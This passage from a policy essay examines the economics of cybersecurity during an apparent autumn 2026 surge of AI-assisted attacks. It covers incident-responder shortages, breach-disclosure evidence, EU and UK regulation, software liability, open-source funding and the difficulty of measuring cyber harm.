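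None of these counts can separate the effect of AI from other changes. Together they make it very likely that many security companies faced a real surge in October, but its size across the whole economy is much less certain.

### When everyone needs help at once

Sygnia, an Israeli company that helps organisations recover from attacks, ran out of available staff on 29 October. Its chief executive, Guy Segal, said it turned away as many victims that day as it had from January to June. Those victims included an American company facing a ransom demand, a cryptocurrency company and several European firms.

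Nothing suggests that the breached organisations shared a supplier or a flawed product, so their breaches may have been independent failures in Welburn and Strong's terms. But they needed the same specialists at the same time, so each attack made recovery slower or harder for the others. Separate incidents can therefore become a systemic event when victims rely on the same responders, even without a common-cause failure or a cascade through suppliers.

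Suppose all response firms together can take 100 cases a month and normally receive 90. If cases rise by two thirds to 150 in October, 50 victims have to wait. If demand returns to 90 in November, the firms can clear only ten waiting cases a month, so the queue lasts until the end of March. One more victim in October would therefore add at least five months of waiting in total, spread across the queue, whereas one more in an ordinary month would delay nobody.

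A company deciding how much to spend on defence has no reason to count the delay its own breach would cause for other victims who need a response team. This externality is largest when attacks are most frequent. Preventing a breach in a quiet month mainly benefits the company and its customers, but during a surge it also frees a response team to help another victim.

The queue in the example is simpler than a real one. Victims that can't find help may use less experienced firms, repair their own systems or pay the ransom. Response firms can work longer hours for a while, though Veeam and the Japanese telecoms company NTT both describe exhausted staff. Sabin (2026), in *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines*, reported that defenders were facing attacks, newly found flaws and false alarms at once.

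A company can protect itself by paying a response firm in advance for priority. Sygnia's difficulty was with new business, so its existing customers probably fared better. But priority for one company means a longer wait for another, unless the fees pay for more specialists. Like a defence that diverts attackers, priority can benefit the buyer while doing little for society. Response firms also have little reason to employ people who would be idle in most months, much as insurers find it expensive to hold capital for a rare catastrophe.

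Attackers also ran short of capacity. According to Segal, the American company agreed to pay its ransom, but the criminals said they were too busy and asked it to wait. If AI makes breaking in easy, the work of negotiating with victims and collecting the money may limit how many attacks criminals can profit from. That could slow the growth of ransomware, but victims whose systems are already locked could wait longer to get them back.

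### Old weaknesses and new attackers

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It found that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that organisations could have prevented nearly everything it saw by following established good practice, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. In *Cyber chief*, the NCSC blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed. These findings support the idea of a slow build-up.

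In January 2026 the British government said that its approach to its own cybersecurity had failed, and that it could not meet its target of securing all government organisations against known flaws by 2030.

But a backlog grows too slowly to explain the surge. Even if the organisation with 200 open flaws and 100 new ones a year had fixed nothing between May and October, its backlog would have grown by only about a fifth, while the number of incidents that Marsh's clients reported more than doubled. Something else must have changed, and the best candidate is the attackers' tools.

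The NCSC describes free programs that let AI run much of an attack, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. Security professionals originally designed these programs to test defences. The agency says they provide no technique that typical attackers lacked. Their advantage is that they work quickly, search exhaustively and cost little to run on many targets. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC likewise expects AI to change attackers' speed and scale more than their goals.

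The number of breaches is roughly proportional to the number of weaknesses multiplied by the chance that somebody tries each one. If AI doubles that chance, breaches double, but they stay about level if organisations have already halved their weaknesses. The sudden change in attackers explains why the wave came in the autumn of 2026, and the slow build-up of weaknesses helps to explain why it did so much damage.

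The PHP flaws fit this account less neatly, because the organisations that ran PHP couldn't have fixed them before the researchers found them.

Most of the effect of such discoveries may still lie ahead. British officials said in early November that companies were finding many more flaws, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The Linux project alone had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month in its kernel, the core of the operating system. If attackers were still mostly using older weaknesses, organisations that are slow to install these fixes could face a further wave of attacks.

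The October attacks are only moderate evidence that organisations had been spending too little, since leaving a minor weakness open could be reasonable while few attackers looked for it. That became harder to justify during 2026. In June, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes the United States and Britain, warned that AI would transform cyber attacks within months, and the open letter followed in August. An organisation that still budgets for the attackers of 2024 is probably spending less than its own interests require.

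For now, the AI tools are noisy, and the NCSC says defenders can easily detect them. This helps only organisations that monitor their networks and have someone ready to respond. The NCSC warns that later tools may be quieter.

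## Evidence on remedies: disclosure, liability, subsidies and shared defence

Established good practice would have stopped nearly all the AI-assisted attacks that British specialists saw in the autumn of 2026, so it matters what would make organisations adopt it. Disclosure could help where leaders or customers lack information, liability where companies leave others to bear the harm, and public money where one defence protects everybody. Researchers have studied disclosure far more than the other two, mostly because American states adopted it at different times, which made comparisons possible.

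### Telling customers about breaches

Between 2003 and 2018, every American state passed a law requiring organisations to tell people when a breach exposed their personal data. Schneier explains in *State Data Breach Notification Laws* that such laws reduce the externality by making companies face more of the true cost of a breach. People who receive a notice can also protect themselves, for instance by freezing their credit record so that thieves can't open accounts in their name.

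*Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compared US states with and without disclosure laws, using complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. It found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. Breaches caused at most 35% of the thefts with a known origin, so total identity theft fell by about 2% or less. If losses fell in proportion, the laws saved up to $1.2 billion of the $56 billion a year that identity theft cost. An early version of the paper, with data ending in 2007, found that the laws reduced breach-related identity theft by only 2%, rather than 6.1%.

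Even the 6.1% doesn't show that companies spent more on security, because customers who protected themselves could have produced the whole effect. Breach counts don't resolve this either because, as Romanosky and colleagues point out, many breaches are counted only when a law makes companies report them.

*Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (2023) found no decrease in the number or size of breaches after states passed these laws. Better reporting could have hidden a real decrease. But the study also found no long-term fall in the misuse of stolen data. That finding is harder to attribute to better reporting, and it conflicts with the earlier result. Vaaler (2023), in *State Breach Notification Laws Aren't Working. But They Could*, suggests that companies may be buying insurance instead of improving their defences, and that it is hard to find partners who protect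 data better.

The details of a breach notification law may matter more than whether a state has one. Kesari (2024) compared states that adopted particular provisions with weighted combinations of states that hadn't yet done so. According to the abstract, reproduced in Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work*, the basic duty to notify customers had a small effect, while a duty to notify state regulators cut reports of identity theft by about 10%. Notified customers can do little to punish a company, but a regulator can investigate it. Laws that didn't exempt low-risk breaches raised reports of identity theft by 4%. People who receive frequent letters may learn to ignore them, or the letters may prompt more victims to complain.

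Customers may not punish breached companies much in any case. In 2014 thieves stole 56 million card numbers from the American home improvement chain Home Depot. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, examined 20 weeks of debit card payments at 302 of its stores. Angry customers could switch more easily where Lowe's, the main rival, was close, so they compared the 188 stores within three miles of a Lowe's with the 114 that were farther away. They found no evidence that revenue fell and concluded that notification laws may be ineffective.

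That conclusion is too strong for the data. The estimated effect on sales is about zero, but it is too imprecise to rule out a fall of 16%. The number of visits gives a more precise estimate, which makes a fall of more than about 5% unlikely. Home Depot's revenue was about $83 billion, so even a 2% fall lasting a year would have cost it $1.7 billion in sales. Lawsuits could also deter companies from being careless when the risk of losing customers doesn't.

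Critics of notification laws, cited by Romanosky and colleagues, argued that the externality was never large because businesses bore about 90% of the cost of identity theft in surveys. But those businesses included banks and shops that accepted stolen cards, as well as the companies that had lost the data, so a retailer that lost data could still pass the cost of fraud on to a bank.

### Telling investors

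In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule requiring listed companies to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, which roughly means important to investors. Companies must also describe each year how they manage cyber risk. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, had argued for mandatory disclosure in *The Economic Costs of Cyber Risk* (2021), on the grounds that investors would reward secure companies if they could identify them.

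FDD's evidence came from Intangic, a company that rates digital risk. American companies with good ratings outperformed those with bad ones by 46% over three years, but well-run companies may do well for many reasons. Intangic also used a model to estimate that a hypothetical three-day attack on 600 small and medium-sized businesses would cost $77.8 billion. That is about $130 million for each business, so almost all of the cost must come from assumed effects on other firms.

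Disclosure to investors can correct misjudgement, but it does much less about externalities. An incident that costs a large company $1 million and its customers $50 million may not be material to investors if courts won't make the company pay for its customers' losses.

The disclosures also say little about losses. The Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* reports that only seven of nearly 200 incident reports included a cost estimate. Companies seldom know the cost within four days, so they would have to add it in a later update. These filings can't show whether the rule made companies spend more on security.

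The main objection is that early disclosure helps criminals. RANE, a risk consultancy, warns that ransomware groups can exploit the information. In November 2023, a month before the duty to disclose took effect, the ransomware group ALPHV said it had reported a victim to the SEC for failing to disclose its attack.

The rule was still in force in June 2026, when bank groups were lobbying against it. *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule* (Pape, 2026) reports that the same groups wanted Congress to keep a law on confidential threat-sharing. The two positions are compatible, because a confidential warning can help other defenders without revealing anything to investors or criminals. It also puts no public pressure on the careless company.

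The SEC could still narrow the rule. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, Atkins (2026) opened a review of the SEC's main disclosure requirements, which include the annual description of cyber risk management. In May the SEC also proposed letting most listed companies disclose less, based on their size. Lawyers nevertheless expected the SEC to keep scrutinising companies' cybersecurity, according to Bloomberg Government's *Companies Weigh AI Cyber Risks in Disclosures to Atkins' SEC* (2026).

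### Minimum standards

European governments rely more on direct requirements. These can work even when a company understands the risk perfectly and would prefer to leave it to other people. The fines in the table are maximums, and the higher of the two amounts applies:

| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Highest fine | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 directive (EU) | Mostly medium and large organisations in 18 sectors, including energy and health | Manage cyber risk, check suppliers, give warning of serious incidents within 24 hours | €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover | EU countries had until October 2024 to adopt it |
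| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Makers of software and connected devices | Design products securely, fix flaws for at least five years in most cases, report exploited flaws | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover | Reporting from 11 September 2026, most other duties from 11 December 2027 |
| Product Liability Directive (EU) | Makers of products, now including software | Compensate people for injury and for damage to private property or data | None (courts award compensation) | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
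| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (UK), as introduced | Essential services, data centres, larger IT service providers and critical suppliers | Manage cyber risk, give warning of incidents within 24 hours and a full report within 72 | £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | Introduced in November 2025, with many details left to later regulations |

NIS2 also requires top managers to approve and oversee their organisation's security measures, and requires countries to make managers answerable for failures. This gives executives a personal reason to care about risks that the company's accounts don't show. But in May 2025, seven months after the deadline for putting the directive into national law, the European Commission was still warning 19 of the 27 EU countries that they had not fully done so.

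The effect of a fine depends on when regulators impose it. The hypothetical company from earlier refused a $500,000 measure that would save it $100,000 a year and everyone else $1 million. Suppose it has a turnover of $1 billion and could be fined $20 million for lacking the measure. If the regulator acts only after a large incident, which has a 0.1% chance each year, the expected fine is $20,000, far less than the $400,000 the company saves by refusing. If inspectors had a more than 2% chance each year of catching the company even without an incident, the expected fine would exceed that saving and the company would do better to comply. Regular inspections can therefore matter more than large maximum fines, but they cost money and need qualified staff.

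Standards can also require the wrong thing. The Atlantic Council describes how the US standards agency once recommended complicated passwords and frequent changes. People switched between similar passwords and added predictable endings such as "123!", which attackers learned to guess. A rule based on that advice would have made organisations spend money on measures that weakened their security. Regulators can partly avoid this by specifying results, such as how quickly critical fixes are installed, and letting organisations choose the method.

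Both NIS2 and the British bill leave out many weak organisations. NIS2 exempts most small firms, which spares many of them costs they couldn't justify but also leaves out many trailing-edge organisations. The British bill as introduced didn't cover central government departments, including the one that pays pensions and suffered the November attack.

### Making software makers pay

Liability puts the cost of a flaw on the party that can fix it once for everyone. Suppose a software maker could remove a flaw before release for $1 million. If it doesn't, each of its 10,000 customers can either spend $500 on protection or expect to lose $1,000. Protecting every customer would cost $5 million, and doing nothing would cost $10 million. A maker that doesn't have to pay for the losses saves $1 million by leaving the flaw in. If courts made it pay even a fifth of the losses, or $2 million, it would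 remove the flaw.

For some kinds of harm, the EU's Product Liability Directive requires an injured person to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. A maker can also be liable for failing to supply security updates.

However, the directive doesn't cover most of what a systemic incident costs. Only individuals can claim, and a company's lost income doesn't count. Airlines and banks that stopped operating after an event like CrowdStrike's faulty update would get nothing, although a patient injured by a failed medical device might. The Cyber Resilience Act reaches further because it regulates the product itself, regardless of who would bear the loss. Liability is also a weak deterrent for a small maker whose assets are worth much less than the damage it could do.

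The usual objection to liability is that fear of lawsuits will make software more expensive and slow down new products. These are real drawbacks, though some delay would be worthwhile if makers now release products too early, as Anderson argued. Liability can also make customers careless, because they would have less reason to install fixes if the maker paid for every loss. Courts would therefore have to reduce the compensation for customers who ignored fixes.

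Open-source software, whose code anyone may use and change, is the hardest case for liability. A volunteer who earns nothing from a program can't pay for the damage a flaw causes to thousands of companies, and would probably stop publishing if the law demanded it. Both EU laws therefore exempt free software developed outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into its product becomes responsible for the whole product. The Cyber Resilience Act also gives lighter duties to foundations that support open-source projects, and exempts them from fines.

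This puts responsibility on those who profit from programs like Log4j. However, a maintainer who starts selling a paid version may take on duties designed for a company. Manufacturers may also respond to the law by sending volunteers long security questionnaires instead of money or code, which would add to the work of a group that is already too small.

### Free warnings and paid maintainers

Governments can also provide some defence themselves. CISA scans organisations' internet-facing systems for free on request, and warns other organisations when it finds a flaw in their systems that ransomware groups use. It reported sending 1,754 such warnings in 2023, and that organisations had fixed, protected or disconnected the vulnerable device in 852 cases (49%). Some would have done so without a warning.

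A randomised experiment gives better evidence. After the Heartbleed flaw became public in 2014, researchers led by Zakir Durumeric scanned the internet for vulnerable machines and warned roughly half of the operators. About 40% of the warned group fixed the flaw over the following days, compared with 27% of the others. Hydari and colleagues cite another study in which firms improved their security after researchers told them about their weaknesses.

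These studies come close to the test of misjudgement proposed at the start, because a warning changes only what an organisation knows. Some organisations had evidently been neglecting their own interests, but most of the warned operators in the Heartbleed experiment still hadn't acted.

The evidence for sharing information between companies is weaker and comes largely from models like those of Gordon and Bono. Companies benefit from each other's warnings whether or not they contribute their own, and they may fear lawsuits or embarrassment if they contribute. Legal protection reduces that fear but gives them no reason to do the extra work of sharing.

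Funding open-source maintenance fits Varian's best-shot case, in which one good effort protects everyone. OpenSSL, the library that contained the Heartbleed flaw, had been receiving about $2,000 a year in donations, and large technology companies began to fund it only after the flaw became public. One US federal department spent 33,000 hours responding to the Log4j flaw, equal to about 17 years of work by a full-time maintainer. A maintainer might not have found the flaw, but many departments and companies were paying for the same clean-up.

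Such grants probably fund more new work per dollar than the general subsidy in Baksy and Caratelli's model, which mostly pays for staff firms would have hired anyway. They also fit the proposals for public goods that Athey and colleagues discuss. The main objection is that someone has to choose which of thousands of projects to fund, and the important ones may become obvious only after they fail. Grants also can't immediately supply experienced reviewers for the AI-generated reports that maintainers receive.

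### Cybersecurity as public health

In *Applying Public Health Systematic Approaches to Cybersecurity*, Dykstra and Yurcik (2026) want the US government to organise these efforts as it organises disease control. Their proposed Cyber Public Health System would set standard definitions, collect incident reports, fund research, test which defences work and coordinate the response to large attacks. They point out that American life expectancy has risen by more than 30 years since 1900 and attribute 25 of those years to public health.

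Their economic argument is that security is a public good, so private organisations buy too little of it and government has to supply the rest. This fits a published warning or a software fix very well, but a company's firewall or backups much less well, because most of their benefit goes to the company that pays for them.

Dykstra and Yurcik also argue that a bank with strong defences helps everyone by forcing attackers to develop new methods. The bank's defences might instead harm others if attackers use those methods against hospitals with weaker defences.

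The comparison with vaccination works for malicious software that spreads by itself. Suppose each infected computer would infect three others if none had the patch. If 70% have it, each infects only 0.9 on average and the outbreak dies out, which protects many unpatched computers. But an attacker who scans the whole internet doesn't need one victim to reach the next. If 70% of 1,000 computers are patched, the attacker can still find and attack all of the other 300. AI makes this kind of search easier, so the protection that patched organisations give to others may matter less than it did when WannaCry spread.

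Germs evolve, but unlike criminals they cannot study a published defence and look for a way round it. Dykstra and Yurcik stress another difference, that technicians can wipe and restart a computer. They see this as an advantage because researchers can try a defence, measure the result and quickly try another. The Heartbleed experiment shows that such tests are possible, but they are much harder for rare catastrophes.

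A cybersecurity statistics agency would help governments discover which rules and subsidies close the gap between the private and social benefits of security investment, but it wouldn't close that gap alone. Public health relies on sewers, vaccines and enforceable rules as well as mandatory reporting.

### The case for fewer rules

R Street Institute's *Freer is Safer* (2026), by Nicholas Thielman, takes almost the opposite view. R Street is an American think tank that favours free markets. Thielman opposes new mandates, more public funding and government-backed reinsurance because he thinks officials are badly placed to foresee new threats. He argues that open markets reward people who discover better defences and let firms quickly redirect resources after an attack.

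Thielman supports this with past disasters. The 2011 tsunami in Japan cost about $220 billion and Hurricane Katrina cost $125 billion, and both societies recovered. The highest estimate he cites for a catastrophic cyber attack is $62 billion. He thinks economic freedom helps countries recover, but freer countries are often richer too, so it is hard to tell how much freedom contributed to the recovery.

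The password advice supports Thielman's doubts about central planning, and overlapping rules can take staff away from defence. But an ability to recover doesn't answer the externality argument, since markets do little to reward a company that prevents losses to others. Free scanning requires nothing of the organisations that receive it, so objections to mandates don't apply to it.

The R Street Institute's other proposals are easier to combine with public action. Its *AI Makes the Cybersecurity Game Faster, Not New* (2026), by Ed Tarnowski, argues that banks, hospitals and utilities stay vulnerable for longer while they wait for the most powerful defensive tools. Auburn University's *How the Economics of Cybersecurity Favor Attackers* also urges caution about regulation and calls for stronger government action against criminals. It cites an estimate that police solved less than 1% of cybercrimes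 in 2018, against 18% of property crimes. Better policing would reduce attacks without asking victims to spend more, though many attackers live in countries that won't arrest them.

### Judging remedies without a measure of harm

R Street and its opponents can't settle their argument with existing data. The Atlantic Council argues that governments know neither how much harm cyber incidents do nor which policies reduce it. R Street Institute's *Rebooting Congressional Cybersecurity Oversight* also complains that the field lacks accepted measures. When auditors criticised the US national cybersecurity strategy for not including measures of its results, the office responsible replied that no such measures existed in the field.

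The Atlantic Council compares estimates of cyber losses in 2022. The International Monetary Fund counted about $5 billion in reported losses worldwide, while the FBI counted $10.3 billion for the United States alone. A White House official used a worldwide figure of $8.4 trillion, nearly 1,700 times the IMF's. A law that cost $50 billion a year would cost about ten times the total losses on the lowest estimate, but less than 1% of them on the highest.

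Governments mostly count activities, such as flaws found or organisations that have adopted a defence, instead of measuring harm. These figures can improve while the harm grows. For example, the United States stepped up its operations against ransomware groups, and Microsoft then reported that attacks on its customers had nearly tripled. The operations may have failed, or attacks might have risen even more without them.

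The Atlantic Council recommends that existing reporting rules require consistent, updated estimates of harm, and that one federal agency combine and publish them. This would make some remedies testable fairly soon. If serious incidents in one sector fell from 100 to 80 a year after a new rule, the change could easily be due to chance, but the same 20% fall across a country, from 1,000 to 800, would be very unlikely to happen by chance, provided that the incidents are mostly independent and reporting hasn't changed.

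Total losses would be a worse test, because a single giant incident could hide an improvement. Even with excellent records, governments couldn't tell within a decade whether a policy had made a once-in-200-years catastrophe rarer. For such events, they would have to rely on indirect measures, such as how many essential services depend on one supplier and how long those services take to recover from a backup.

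### Which remedies can work in time

Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months. Attackers' capabilities could advance by two or three times that gap before the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act begin in December 2027. Compensation claims under the Product Liability Directive will take longer still, because someone must first be harmed and then win in court.

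Warnings can work within days, and so can orders to fix a particular flaw, such as CISA's three-day deadline for the PHP flaws. Within months, governments could also pay for emergency patching at hospitals and water utilities, or give them access to defensive AI. These measures need people who can install the fixes, and the shortage of specialists in October 2026 suggests that this help needs to be arranged before a surge.

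Slow remedies are still useful against AI-driven attacks, because organisations will keep using products designed in 2028 for many years. Makers will also start changing their designs before the deadlines if they expect regulators to enforce them. But a secure new product doesn't help a hospital that can't afford to replace its old one. For such organisations, scanning, paid help with patching and tested backups can reduce their risk years before liability does.
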